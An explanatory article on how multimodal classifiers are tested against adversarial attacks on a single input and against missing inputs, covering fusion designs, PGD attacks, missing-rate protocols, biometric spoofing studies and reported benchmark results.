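# Uni-modal attacks and missing inputs in multimodal classifiers

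## What is a multimodal classifier, and what can go wrong with one of its inputs?

A multimodal classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a label using two or more kinds of input, called modalities. Common modalities include images, text, audio, video and lidar (distance readings from a scanning laser). Some multimodal classifiers recognise what is happening in a video from its frames and soundtrack. Others judge a speaker's mood from face, voice and words. Object detectors for self-driving cars, which locate objects as well as label them, similarly combine camera images and lidar.

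One input can fail while the others stay intact. An attacker may alter it to make the model give a wrong label, which is a uni-modal attack. Or the input may not arrive, which researchers call a missing modality. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists these as two separate kinds of disturbance, alongside multi-modal attacks, in which the attacker alters several inputs together. Designers generally expect the intact inputs to make up for the bad one, and much of the research is about when they do.

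### From a video clip to a label

*Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion* (Nagrani, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a multimodal classifier that, among other tasks, sorts ten-second video clips into 309 classes of sound. Given a clip of a barking dog, the model samples some frames and converts the soundtrack into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. It cuts the frames and spectrogram into small patches and turns each patch into a token, a fixed-length list of numbers. It adds a vector to each token to mark its position. It also puts an extra token, called the classification token, at the start of each modality's sequence.

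The tokens then pass through twelve transformer layers. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of other tokens, an operation called attention. As long as frame tokens draw only on frame tokens, and sound tokens only on sound tokens, the model acts as two separate encoders, one for each modality. Fusion, the step that combines modalities, starts at the first layer where tokens of one kind can draw on tokens of the other. After the last layer, a linear classifier converts each of the two classification tokens into a score for every class. The model averages the two sets of scores and picks the class with the highest average.

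The type of fusion depends on the fusion layer, the first layer where frame and sound tokens mix. If the tokens mix from the first layer on, the model uses early fusion. If they never mix and the model only averages the scores from frames and sound, it uses late fusion. Anything in between is mid fusion. One reason to wait a few layers, according to Nagrani and colleagues, is that the first layers process low-level features such as edges and corners, which have no particular sound. They also tried restricting all exchange between frames and sound to four added "bottleneck" tokens.

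Most of the models in this field fit a more general formula, which Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) use in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* for mid and late fusion:

f(x) = h(g₁(x₁), g₂(x₂), …, gₖ(xₖ))

Here x₁ to xₖ are the k inputs, each g is the encoder for one input, and h is everything from fusion to the class scores. In the simplest case, which Yang, Wei and colleagues analyse, h joins the outputs of two encoders end to end and applies a linear classifier. The score for "dog barking" is then the sum of a part from the frames, a part from the sound, and a constant.

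Papers do not use the names of the fusion types consistently. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of models for cancer data, follows the common usage: early fusion merges raw or barely processed inputs, intermediate fusion merges learned features, and late fusion merges separate predictions by voting, averaging or a further classifier. But *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) uses "early fusion" for joining image and text embeddings, which are learned features. Its mid fusion joins the class scores of two separate classifiers and its late fusion joins their probabilities, so most other papers would call both late. A claim that one type of fusion is more robust than another is therefore hard to interpret without checking where the model combines its inputs.

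### An input that an attacker alters

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen so that a model misclassifies it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes such changes as evasion attacks. These take place once a model is in use, unlike poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with training.

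The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. For images and sound, it is normally a limit on a norm, which measures the size of the change. Under the maximum norm, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. The Euclidean norm limits the overall change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest stay the same. Norms make little sense for words, so researchers tend to count replacements instead. In their experiments, Yang, Lin and colleagues allowed 8/256 for video frames, 0.8 for audio and one replaced word per sentence for text. These budgets have no common unit, so if a model withstands the attack on its frames but fails under the attack on its audio, the difference may be partly due to the budgets.

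Now take the clip again, with frames x₁, sound x₂ and correct label y. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's scores move away from the correct label. A uni-modal attack on the frames is the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x₁ + δ, x₂), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ₚ is the chosen norm. The sound x₂ stays as it was. It still matters to the attack, though, because the maximisation runs through the whole model: the most damaging change to these frames depends on the sound that goes with them. Averaging the resulting loss over many clips, and comparing it with the loss on clean clips, gives the model's sensitivity to its frames. Its sensitivity to sound is a separate figure, and the two may be far apart.

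Unlike noise, an attack in this sense is a worst case. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, mostly consider random corruption of one sensor, such as a camera at night. The maximum loss over all permitted changes is at least as large as the loss from one random change of permitted size, and it may be much larger. Attack algorithms only approximate this maximum, so a model that withstands one of them may still fail under another change within the budget.

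### An input that never arrives

*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a null symbol, ⊥, for a missing modality, so a video clip without its soundtrack becomes (x₁, ⊥). A neural network computes with numbers, so a numerical placeholder has to represent the symbol. The paper names three options: a special mask token, a stream of zeros, or a vector that the model has learned for the purpose. Some systems fill the gap with random values or with data copied from a similar example, according to the survey *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

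A waveform of zeros is silence, and many real clips are silent. A model that receives zeros in place of missing audio may therefore treat the missing recording as a recording of a quiet scene. A learned vector avoids this confusion, but only if the model was trained on examples with missing audio.

Neither a small adversarial perturbation nor a missing input is a mild version of the other. The perturbation leaves nearly all the content of the frames in place but pushes the scores in the most harmful direction available. When an input is missing, all of its content is lost, but nobody chose the placeholder to mislead the classifier. No budget limits how far the placeholder can be from the true input, and it will usually lie far outside the small region around that input that an attacker may search.

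In a within-modality gap, only parts of an input are missing, as when a network connection drops some of the frames. *Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* (2025) represents both gaps and whole missing modalities with masks of ones and zeros. For whole missing modalities, the mask has one entry per modality, so a zero for audio removes the entire soundtrack. For gaps, each modality has its own mask with one entry per time step. A 50 per cent rate of gaps therefore leaves about half of every input, while the same rate for whole modalities removes half of the inputs entirely. The *MSRGF* paper (2026), which presents a method for judging sentiment from incomplete video, notes that even a very high rate of gaps leaves scattered observations that a model can use. Repeating the previous frame may be enough to replace a dropped one, but a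 missing soundtrack leaves nothing to repeat. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MissMAC-Bench*, treat whole-modality absence as the harder problem because the missing modality provides no context and the model has to draw on the relations between modalities.

### What a threat model has to state

A claim that a classifier is robust can be tested only if it comes with a threat model, which specifies the conditions under which the system is supposed to work. Almost every classifier will fail if the attacker may replace the frames with any picture, and none will if the attacker may change nothing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that defences proposed without a threat model tend to be either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For attacks, a threat model usually covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A system with several inputs needs a few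 more details, because any of those inputs may also fail without an attack.

A description of an input failure has to name the affected input and the cause. Besides attackers, Wu and colleagues list faulty sensors, lost transmissions, cost and privacy. A hospital, for example, may lack one kind of scan because the procedure is invasive or because the patient's data are protected. In another of their examples, the inclinometer of NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity failed after extreme swings in temperature, and engineers had to change how the navigation software starts up. The cause matters because it determines when an input fails. Sensors on cars often fail in extreme weather or poor light, according to *ICYM2I* (2025), which adds that the makers of driving datasets may filter such samples out. Camera images may therefore be missing in the same scenes that are hard for the remaining sensors,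 and a test that deletes camera images at random will not reproduce this.

Yang, Lin and colleagues justify considering only one bad input by observing that sensors without a physical link seldom fail together. This reasoning is persuasive for a camera and a lidar on the same car, but less so for an uploaded video, where whoever controls the file controls both the frames and the sound.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about its workings and may only be able to submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. Vassilev and colleagues also count adaptive attacks, which take full account of any defence, as white-box. Faults involve no attacker, so the relevant knowledge is how much the designers know in advance. Many researchers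 train and test a model with the same pattern of missing inputs, and Lin and colleagues object that this gives the model information about failures that it would not have in use.

The budget is the size of the permitted change or, for a missing modality, the whole input. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if it gives the label the attacker wanted. Success rates under different goals measure different risks, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing them directly. A classifier with a missing input can be compared with the same model given all its inputs, or with a unimodal model trained and used on the remaining input alone. Sui and colleagues also use the unimodal comparison. A multimodal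 classifier that does worse than the unimodal model has gained nothing from its extra training data in that situation.

Finally, using the symbol ⊥ assumes that the system can detect a bad input. An empty data stream is easy to notice, but a broken microphone that keeps sending zeros is not, and attacks are even harder to detect. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so building a detector is not an easier alternative to building a robust classifier.

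### Redundant and complementary information

Kim and Ghosh separate two benefits that people expect from fusion. The first is accuracy, because several inputs together carry at least as much information about the label as any one of them, and more if they complement each other. The second is protection against the failure of a single input, which depends on the inputs sharing information. In their example, a camera supplies colour, a lidar supplies depth, and both show whether an object is present. If the lidar fails, the camera can still show whether an object is present, but not its depth.

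Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, make the distinction measurable. They split the information that two inputs X₁ and X₂ carry about a label Y into four parts, in bits:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, available from either input. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each input. S is synergy, the information available only from both inputs together. It equals the total information the inputs actually give about the label, minus the smallest total under any joint distribution that keeps each input's own relation to the label but may change how the inputs go together. Complementary information, in the broad sense, is everything except R.

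Suppose both inputs are fair coin tosses, 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when they differ. The inputs then carry one bit of information about the label, all of it synergy. With only one input, no classifier can do better than chance, however it is trained. *BioSync* (2026), a study of wearable sensors, builds a similar case in which the class depends on the sign of the product of a heart signal and a brain signal. If the label is instead 1 only when both inputs are 1, redundancy is 0.31 bits and synergy is 0.5 bits. The best possible accuracy with one input is then 75 per cent, the same as always answering 0, so redundancy does not guarantee that the remaining input improves accuracy.

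When X₂ is missing, only the information R + U₁ remains, which limits how well any classifier can perform. This limit varies between datasets. VGGSound, the dataset behind the barking-dog example, was built using image classifiers to ensure that the source of the sound is visible in each clip, so much of the information is redundant by design. An attack is harder to handle than a missing input because the altered input still contributes evidence for a wrong label. With three inputs, two clean ones can in principle outvote the altered one, but when there are only two and they disagree, the fusion step needs some other reason to prefer one of them.

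Redundancy in the data also doesn't guarantee that a trained model uses it. Kim and Ghosh show this with a linear model in which camera and lidar each carry an exact copy of the shared information. The model gives each copy a weight, and any two weights with the right sum produce no error on clean data, so training on clean data gives no reason to prefer one split to another. If nearly all the weight falls on the lidar's copy, noise in the lidar does great damage and noise in the camera very little. With an even split, replacing the lidar input with zeros removes half of the shared contribution from the prediction, even though the camera still carries all the shared information. To recover that half, the model would have to change its weights when the lidar drops out.

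## How are uni-modal attacks and missing inputs tested?

To test a classifier against a uni-modal attack, researchers must find a harmful change within the perturbation budget. Even one video frame can be changed in too many ways to try them all, so most tests use the gradient of the loss to find a harmful one. Testing missing inputs requires no search, because the tester just removes them. The result depends on which inputs are removed, how often, and what replaces them.

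### Projected gradient descent on one input

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Take the barking-dog clip again, with frames x₁, sound x₂ and label y. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss. PGD leaves the weights alone and changes the frames to raise it. (The name comes from optimisation, where the same method usually goes downhill.) It starts with no change, or a small random one, and repeats three operations:

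1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the frames. This gives one number for each pixel value, which shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.
2. Take a step. Under the maximum norm, every pixel value moves by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back into the budget. Any pixel value that is now more than ε from its original returns to the limit.

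In symbols, with Π for the projection:

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x₁ + δ, x₂), y)))

Suppose the budget is 8/256 and each step is 2/256. A pixel value that moves up five times in a row would end up 10/256 above its original value, so the projection sets it back to 8/256 above.

Yang, Lin and colleagues used ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) for each attack. PGD changes the input to increase a chosen loss, so its effect depends on what that loss measures. On EPIC-Kitchens, a dataset of kitchen videos, the model must predict a verb and a noun for each action, and the attack increased the sum of the two losses. For object detection, the loss also included errors in the position of the boxes. PGD only approximates the worst case, so more steps or several random starting points may lower the accuracy further.

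PGD changes inputs by small amounts, which does not work for words. If an attacker adds 0.01 to the numbers that represent "good", the result does not represent any word. Attacks on text therefore replace whole words. Yang, Lin and colleagues chose which word to replace by its saliency, meaning how strongly the model's output depends on it. Replacing a word can also change the correct label. If "a good film" becomes "a bad film", a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake, so attacks of this kind usually allow only words of similar meaning.

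### What a test without an adaptive attack leaves open

PGD in this form is a white-box attack, since computing the gradient requires access to the whole model. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change to the input on a different model and applies it to the target. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a separate classifier on a single modality, attacked it, and fed the altered input to the multimodal model along with clean inputs from the other modalities. The attack used no information about the target's fusion step or its other inputs. However, the single-modality classifier had the same pretrained encoder as the target, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who have no access to any part of the target.

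If a defence adds a component that decides how much to trust each input, an adaptive attack has to compute its gradient through that component too. Otherwise the attack is optimised against the model without that component, and if it fails, the test cannot show whether the defence removed the weakness or only moved it.

Transferred and adaptive attacks can give very different results. On EPIC-Kitchens, Yang, Lin and colleagues compared their own defence with gating, which multiplies each modality's features by a learned weight that depends on the inputs. Under transferred attacks on the audio, gating identified 26.3 per cent of actions correctly and their own defence 27.1 per cent. Under adaptive attacks, gating fell to 7.0 per cent and their own defence to 22.1 per cent. The transfer test alone would not have shown that gating was much weaker.

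Surviving an adaptive attack does not prove that a model is robust. Some defences make the gradient uninformative, so PGD fails to find harmful changes that do exist.

### Comparing budgets

It is hard to rank inputs by vulnerability because attack budgets for pixels, sound and words have no common unit. When Yang, Lin and colleagues tested sentiment analysis of film reviews, a standard model's accuracy at telling positive from negative fell to 56.9 per cent with attacked audio, 51.2 per cent with attacked video and 39.5 per cent with one word replaced. Accuracy fell furthest when the text was attacked, but the replaced word may have been the only one in the sentence that carried an opinion, and a larger audio budget might have reversed the order.

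Using the same attack budget for every input does not solve the problem. For object detection, Yang, Lin and colleagues let the attack change each value by up to 16/256 of its range in the camera image and in two depth maps, one from lidar and one from a pair of cameras. In the camera image, this is a slight change of brightness. If a depth map's range covered distances from 0 to 80 metres, the same budget could move a surface by five metres.

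The size of the input matters as well. In a linear model, the score is the sum of each input value times its weight, and an attacker limited by the maximum norm can shift it by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With weights of 0.001 and a budget of 8/256, an image of 150,000 values allows a shift of 4.7, while a spectrogram of 10,000 values allows 0.3. Two classifiers can still be compared under the same attack on the same input. But showing that one classifier is more sensitive to its frames than to its sound takes more evidence, such as accuracy across a range of budgets for each input and a reason for treating particular budgets as equivalent.

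Researchers sometimes attack features instead of raw inputs. They change the output of one encoder just before fusion, which tests the fusion step separately from weaknesses in the encoder. This also makes text easier to attack, because a sentence's features are continuous numbers even though its words are not. The training method VARMAT also uses perturbed features. However, there may be no image or recording that produces the altered features, so a real attacker may not be able to carry out the same attack. The budget is also hard to interpret, because encoders differ in the scale of their outputs. Yang, Lin and colleagues allowed a change of 3 for every modality, but equal budgets again may not mean equally strong attacks. On audio, the gating defence scored 7.6 per cent under the feature attack, close to its 7.0 per cent under the attack on raw input, which suggests that much of its weakness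 lay in the fusion step.

### Fixed and random removal

Researchers test missing inputs with two main protocols. Both are used in MissMAC-Bench, Lin and colleagues' benchmark for models that judge sentiment or emotion from text, audio and video. In the fixed protocol, every sample loses the same inputs. With three modalities, there are six incomplete settings, three with one input left and three with two. In the random protocol, different samples lose different inputs, as would happen if users had unreliable cameras and microphones.

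The missing rate describes how severe a random test is. If there are N samples and M modalities, and sample i lacks kᵢ of them, then

missing rate = (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_N) / (N × M)

The missing rate is the share of sample-modality pairs that are absent from a dataset. For example, 100 samples with three modalities each make 300 pairs. If 40 samples lack one input and 20 lack two, then 40 + 40 = 80 pairs are absent, and the missing rate is 80/300, or about 0.27. Testers leave at least one input in every sample, because the model cannot classify a sample with none. With M modalities, the rate therefore cannot exceed (M − 1)/M, which is 2/3 for three modalities. Many papers nonetheless report results at 0.7. *Modality-Aware Contrastive and Uncertainty-Regularized Emotion Recognition* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this figure stands for the maximum of 2/3. At that rate, every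 sample has exactly one input left, so the classifier cannot combine modalities.

Different tests can have the same rate. Eighty samples that each lack one input also give a rate of 0.27, and the rate does not show whether the missing inputs were mostly text or mostly audio.

Papers also define the missing rate differently. *Senti-iFusion* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of samples that lack at least one modality, which is 0.6 in the example above and can go up to 1. It also masks parts of the remaining inputs. MissBench, a benchmark by Pham, Le and colleagues (2026), drops each input with a set probability but excludes cases where no input remains. With three inputs and a probability of 0.7, only about 54 per cent of all inputs are missing. A score at 0.7 may therefore come from a much easier test in one paper than in another.

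MissMAC-Bench has two random tests, one based on the missing rate and the other on the probability that a sample loses each input. On IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations with emotion labels, GCNet, a method that reconstructs missing features, reached 47.3 per cent accuracy at a missing rate of 0.7 and 54.0 per cent in the hardest version of the second test. Lin and colleagues recommend the second test as closer to real use. But its hardest version only requires each sample to lack at least one input, so some samples keep two, and this alone could explain the higher accuracy.

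### Uneven missing rates

Modalities rarely go missing equally often. MissBench compares using one missing rate for every modality with using uneven rates that have the same average. At an average of 0.5, for example, the uneven version drops audio with probability 0.2, video with 0.5 and language with 0.8. On CMU-MOSI, a set of 2,199 clips from YouTube film reviews, GCNet's accuracy fell from 65.2 per cent with the shared rate to 55.6 per cent with the uneven rates. On IEMOCAP it fell from 75.3 to 65.2 per cent, but another method, MMIN, stayed at about 55 per cent.

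These drops do not show that unevenness itself is harmful. Pham and colleagues gave language the highest missing rate because many of these models depend on it most, and losing more of the most useful input would probably lower accuracy by itself. Reversing the rates, so that language is seldom missing, would help to separate the two explanations.

MissBench also has two diagnostic measures. One of these, the Modality Learning Index, tracks how much the size of each modality's gradients fluctuates during training, and higher values are supposed to mean less balanced learning. Pham and colleagues report that in tests with two inputs, the index rises consistently when the rates become uneven. But in their own results for audio with video, it is lower with uneven rates in all six comparisons.

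The Modality Equity Index is meant to show whether all inputs contribute to the predictions. For each modality, the tester records how far performance falls in every combination that lacks it, and divides the average fall by its standard deviation. The results, scaled to add up to 1, are the shares p₁ to p_M. The index is then

(log M − H₂) / log M, where H₂ = −log(p₁² + … + p_M²)

According to the paper, an index of 1 means perfect balance and 0 means that one modality dominates, but the printed formula gives the opposite. With three equal shares, H₂ equals log 3 and the index is 0. If one share is 1 and the others are 0, the index is 1. Pham and colleagues report values mostly between 70 and 90 per cent on CMU-MOSI and below 25 per cent on IEMOCAP, and conclude that models use their inputs more evenly on CMU-MOSI. If the numbers follow the printed formula, models use their inputs less evenly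 on CMU-MOSI than on IEMOCAP. That would agree with Zhuang and colleagues, who find that language dominates on CMU-MOSEI, a larger dataset of the same kind, while the inputs contribute more evenly on IEMOCAP.

### Placeholders and training conditions

A test of missing inputs also tests how the model handles the placeholder that replaces them. MissBench uses zeros for all modalities. Li and colleagues use zeros for audio and video, but for text they use the unknown-word marker from the language model BERT. This marker is part of BERT's vocabulary, whereas an audio encoder trained on complete recordings may never have received a long run of zeros.

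The model in *CyIN* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates the features of a missing input from the inputs that remain. On IEMOCAP at a missing rate of 0.7, it reached 48.6 per cent accuracy with these estimates and 41.2 per cent without them. The estimates added no new information about the sample, so the gain came from what the fusion step received in place of the missing features. The experiment does not show how zeros compare with a learned vector.

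Training matters for the same reason. If a model has trained only on complete samples, its loss of accuracy combines the effect of the missing information with its response to an unfamiliar placeholder. A model trained with missing inputs may have learned that the placeholder marks a missing input. MissBench applies its masks in both training and testing, and gives the model a list of which inputs are present. Li and colleagues use the same pattern of missing data throughout. MissMAC-Bench permits random masking in training, but generally not with the rates or masks used in the test. It also requires one set of weights for all combinations of inputs, which rules out a specialist model for each.

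Such choices make results from different papers hard to combine. The LNLN method, given only audio and video on CMU-MOSEI, has an F1 score of 71.7 in MissMAC-Bench and 49.4 in tests by Zhuang and colleagues. The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. Training conditions may explain part of the gap, but the set-ups also differ in other ways.

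MissMAC-Bench summarises the random tests with two measures. Competence is a method's average performance across all levels of missing data, and resilience is the standard deviation of that performance, with smaller values meaning steadier results. In the fixed tests, text mattered far more than the other inputs. For example, MMIN had an F1 score of 85.0 on CMU-MOSI with text alone and 52.3 with audio and video together. With a larger language model, the text score rose to 88.4 and the audio and video score fell to 40.5. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger language models may worsen the imbalance because the rest of the network learns less from audio and video. For a method called EUAR, however, the score with audio and video rose from 25.7 to 49.8.

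### What to compare a score with

Accuracy under attack or with a missing input means little by itself, and should first be compared with the same model's accuracy on clean, complete data. In the object detection experiments of Yang, Lin and colleagues, one defence reduced the score for cars on clean data from 93.5 to 71.4, so a driver would have worse detection on every journey, even without an attack.

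Comparing a multimodal classifier with a unimodal one shows whether fusion has helped. If an input is missing, the unimodal model is one trained on the input that remains. If the audio is attacked, it is an audio-only classifier under the same attack, and the comparison shows whether the clean inputs offer any protection.

With three or more modalities, the corresponding comparison is with an oracle, a multimodal model trained without the affected input. Yang, Lin and colleagues call it an oracle because it assumes perfect knowledge of which input is under attack. On EPIC-Kitchens, the gating defence scored 30.6 per cent on clean data and 7.0 per cent under an adaptive attack on the audio, while the oracle without audio scored 25.6 per cent. About 5 points of the drop come from losing the audio. The other 18.6 points come from continuing to use the altered audio, and a better fusion step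 could in principle avoid that loss.

The oracle is not a strict upper bound, although Yang, Lin and colleagues call it one. Under the transferred attack, gating scored 26.3 per cent, slightly more than the oracle's 25.6. An altered soundtrack still contains most of the original sound, and a model that resists the attack can use it. A missing input leaves nothing to use, so the oracle is a more natural target in that case, although a model trained on all three inputs may still learn something that helps it with two.

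### A model that always gives the same answer

A classifier can lose all ability to tell its inputs apart and still score above chance. Li and colleagues observed this in the sentiment model Self-MM when 90 per cent of the samples lacked at least one modality. The model labelled most clips "weakly negative", and its accuracy was deceptively high. Weakly negative clips make up 22.2 per cent of the CMU-MOSI test set, so a model that always gives this answer is right more often than one that guesses at random among the seven classes (14.3 per cent).

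Their two-class results include similar cases. With audio alone, LNLN had an accuracy of 57.77 per cent and an F1 score of 42.31, and exactly the same figures with video alone. A model that calls every clip negative would produce these numbers if 57.77 per cent of the clips were negative. Its precision on the negative class would be 0.5777 and its recall would be 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5777 / 1.5777 = 0.732. Its F1 on the positive class would be zero, so the average weighted by class size would be 0.5777 × 0.732 = 0.423.

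Such a model can even rank first on accuracy. With video alone, LNLN was slightly more accurate than Senti-iFusion, the method that Li and colleagues propose, which scored 57.62 per cent. But Senti-iFusion's F1 score was 57.36, well above LNLN's 42.31, which indicates that Senti-iFusion was still separating positive clips from negative ones to some degree.

Other papers also report scores that a constant answer would produce. Zhuang and colleagues report an accuracy of 62.85 per cent and an F1 score of 48.51 for three methods on CMU-MOSEI with audio alone. They take accuracy far above F1 as a sign that a model has overfitted to frequent emotions. In MissMAC-Bench, four methods share an F1 score of 42.3 on CMU-MOSI when text is missing, which matches calling every clip negative. Calling every clip positive would give about 25.1, so a difference between two low scores, like those for EUAR,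 may show only which class a failing model predicts.

Resilience does not reveal the problem either, because a model that always gives the same answer has a standard deviation of zero, the best possible value. A simple safeguard is to report the score of a constant answer next to the results. Another is to calculate the share of correct answers within each class and average those shares. With two classes, a constant answer then scores 50 per cent, however common either class is.

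## Do several inputs protect a classifier when one is attacked?

Between 2009 and 2012, biometrics researchers tested systems that check two traits, such as a face and a fingerprint, and found that an impostor could often fool them by faking only one. The common belief had been that an impostor would have to fake both. Later experiments with neural networks found similar failures in tasks from driving to film reviews. A medical study from 2025 reached the opposite conclusion, partly because it compared its attacked classifiers with a weaker alternative.

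### Faking one of two biometric traits

A biometric system compares each trait with a stored sample from the person the user claims to be and gives each comparison a matching score. A fusion rule combines the scores into one number, and the system accepts the user if it reaches a threshold. This is late fusion with two labels, genuine user and impostor. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors that the system accepts.

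A fake biometric trait can change the input by any amount, unlike a small perturbation. The impostor's other trait is real but isn't the target user's, so it should count against acceptance.

In *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010) argued that a second biometric trait may not make a system safer, because each extra sensor is one more point to attack and an intruder may not have to defeat all of them. When they tested a system that combined face and fingerprint, false acceptance rose dramatically if an impostor faked either one.

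The early studies did not make physical fakes. They assumed a worst case, in which fake traits produce the same distribution of matching scores as genuine ones:

p(S_fake) = p(S_genuine)

*Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (2009), by Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, simulated an attack on one trait by combining a score drawn from those of genuine users with an impostor's real score for the other trait. It also proposed two fusion rules that take into account how secure each trait is on its own.

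Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, replaced the worst case with a scale. They modelled the scores as bell curves and set the mean score of the fakes to

μ_fake = α μ_genuine + (1 − α) μ_impostor

with the same formula for the standard deviation. At α = 0 the fake works no better than the impostor's own trait, and at α = 1 its scores match those of the genuine trait. Using scores from 517 people, they set one system to accept 1 per cent of ordinary impostors. When the impostors had fake fingerprints, the system accepted more than half of them once α exceeded 0.15. The fakes were still much closer to an impostor's finger than to the right one.

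The test combined scores using the likelihood ratio, which rejects the fewest genuine users for any given false acceptance rate when the impostors are ordinary and the score distributions are known. For each trait, this rule calculates how much more probable the score is for a genuine user than for an impostor, then multiplies the results. If a fake fingerprint gets a score that is 1,000 times more probable for a genuine user, and the impostor's face gets one that is 20 times more probable for an impostor, the product is 50 to 1 in favour of acceptance. Fake faces were less effective than fake fingerprints because the face scores of genuine users and impostors overlapped more, so they affected the product less. False acceptance still exceeded 10 per cent when the fake faces were good enough.

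Tests with actual fake traits showed that the worst-case assumption was often too pessimistic. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) confirmed that one fake trait could defeat a system that used two, but found that the worst-case assumption could overstate the danger. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) examined the scores of fake fingerprints made from materials such as gelatin, latex and silicone, and of photographs and masks of faces. The scores always lay between those of impostors and genuine users, and they rarely matched the genuine ones. The researchers had also copied the fingerprints with their owners' cooperation, which an ordinary victim would not give.

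A fusion rule designed for perfect fakes may lose too much accuracy when there is no attack. But the results of Akhtar and colleagues suggest that a fake can succeed without being nearly perfect, so a system can be unsafe even if perfect fakes are unrealistic.

Shokouhi (2011), in *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems*, found that fakes made fused systems considerably more vulnerable than they were before the attack, but that these systems were generally still more robust than those with a single trait.

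A second trait also helps more if it is hard to fake. *Evaluating a Bimodal User Verification Robustness Against Synthetic Data Attacks* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) studied phones that check the owner's face and the owner's movement when picking up the phone. Artificially generated data were a serious threat to the face check, but a smaller one to the movement check.

### Random noise in one sensor

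Besides deliberate attacks such as a fake fingerprint, multimodal classifiers can also fail when one input is noisy. Kim and Ghosh tested this on a detector that locates cars in three dimensions from a camera image and lidar. They used KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, and added random noise to one sensor's data at a time. The camera noise was severe, with a standard deviation of three quarters of the full range of pixel values. The lidar noise moved points by about 15 centimetres in each direction.

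They measured average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the real cars and reports few false ones. For the easiest cars, the score was 76.4 out of 100 on clean data. Noise in the more sensitive sensor reduced it to 47.4, while noise in the other left it at about 74. Their linear model predicts this imbalance.

The proposed remedy is to train on the worse of the two failures. Suppose the camera's own information has a weight of 1, the lidar's own information a weight of 2, and the information they share a total weight of 3, which the model can divide between the two sensors. If each number from one sensor has noise of variance σ², the expected squared error is σ² times the sum of that sensor's squared weights.

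| Weight on the camera's copy | Weight on the lidar's copy | Error with a noisy camera | Error with a noisy lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1σ² | 13σ² |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.25σ² | 6.25σ² |
| 2 | 1 | 5σ² | 5σ² |

All three models are perfect on clean data. Training with noise in both sensors at once leads to the even split, because that split has the smallest total error. Training on the larger of the two errors leads to the model in the last row, which relies more on the camera for the shared information because the lidar already has more influence of its own.

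In a deep network, no one knows in advance which weights handle shared information, so Kim and Ghosh alternate between clean and noisy training steps. In a noisy step, they corrupt each sensor in turn and update the network using only the largest resulting loss. For the easiest cars, this raised the score under the more harmful noise from 47.4 to 71.7, while the clean score stayed at about 76. Training with noise in both sensors at once raised the noisy score only to 61.5.

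For cars of moderate difficulty, however, the score under noise rose from 41.8 to 62.1 while the clean score fell from 72.7 to 67.1. The original detector's fusion step averages matching features from the two sensors. Replacing the average with a layer that learns which features to mix raised the score on easy cars under noise from 47.4 to 62.0, without any training on noisy data.

### Attacks on one of three inputs

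These results do not show how a deliberate attack would affect the same kind of model. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested that on three tasks with three inputs each, so the clean inputs always outnumbered the attacked one. Their models joined the features of all three inputs end to end before the final layers.

In EPIC-Kitchens, the inputs are video frames, sound, and motion maps that record how the picture changes from frame to frame. The model picks one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns, and an action counts as correct only if both are right. The other two tasks are detecting objects from a camera image and two depth maps (one from lidar, one from a stereo camera) and predicting the sentiment of film reviews in CMU-MOSI from text, sound and video.

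The table shows the percentage of correct answers for actions and sentiment, and average precision for cars. The last column gives the score of a model trained without the attacked input.

| Task | Attacked input | Budget | Clean | Under attack | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | Frames | 8/256 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 21.9 |
| Kitchen actions | Motion | 8/256 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 23.8 |
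| Kitchen actions | Sound | 0.8 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
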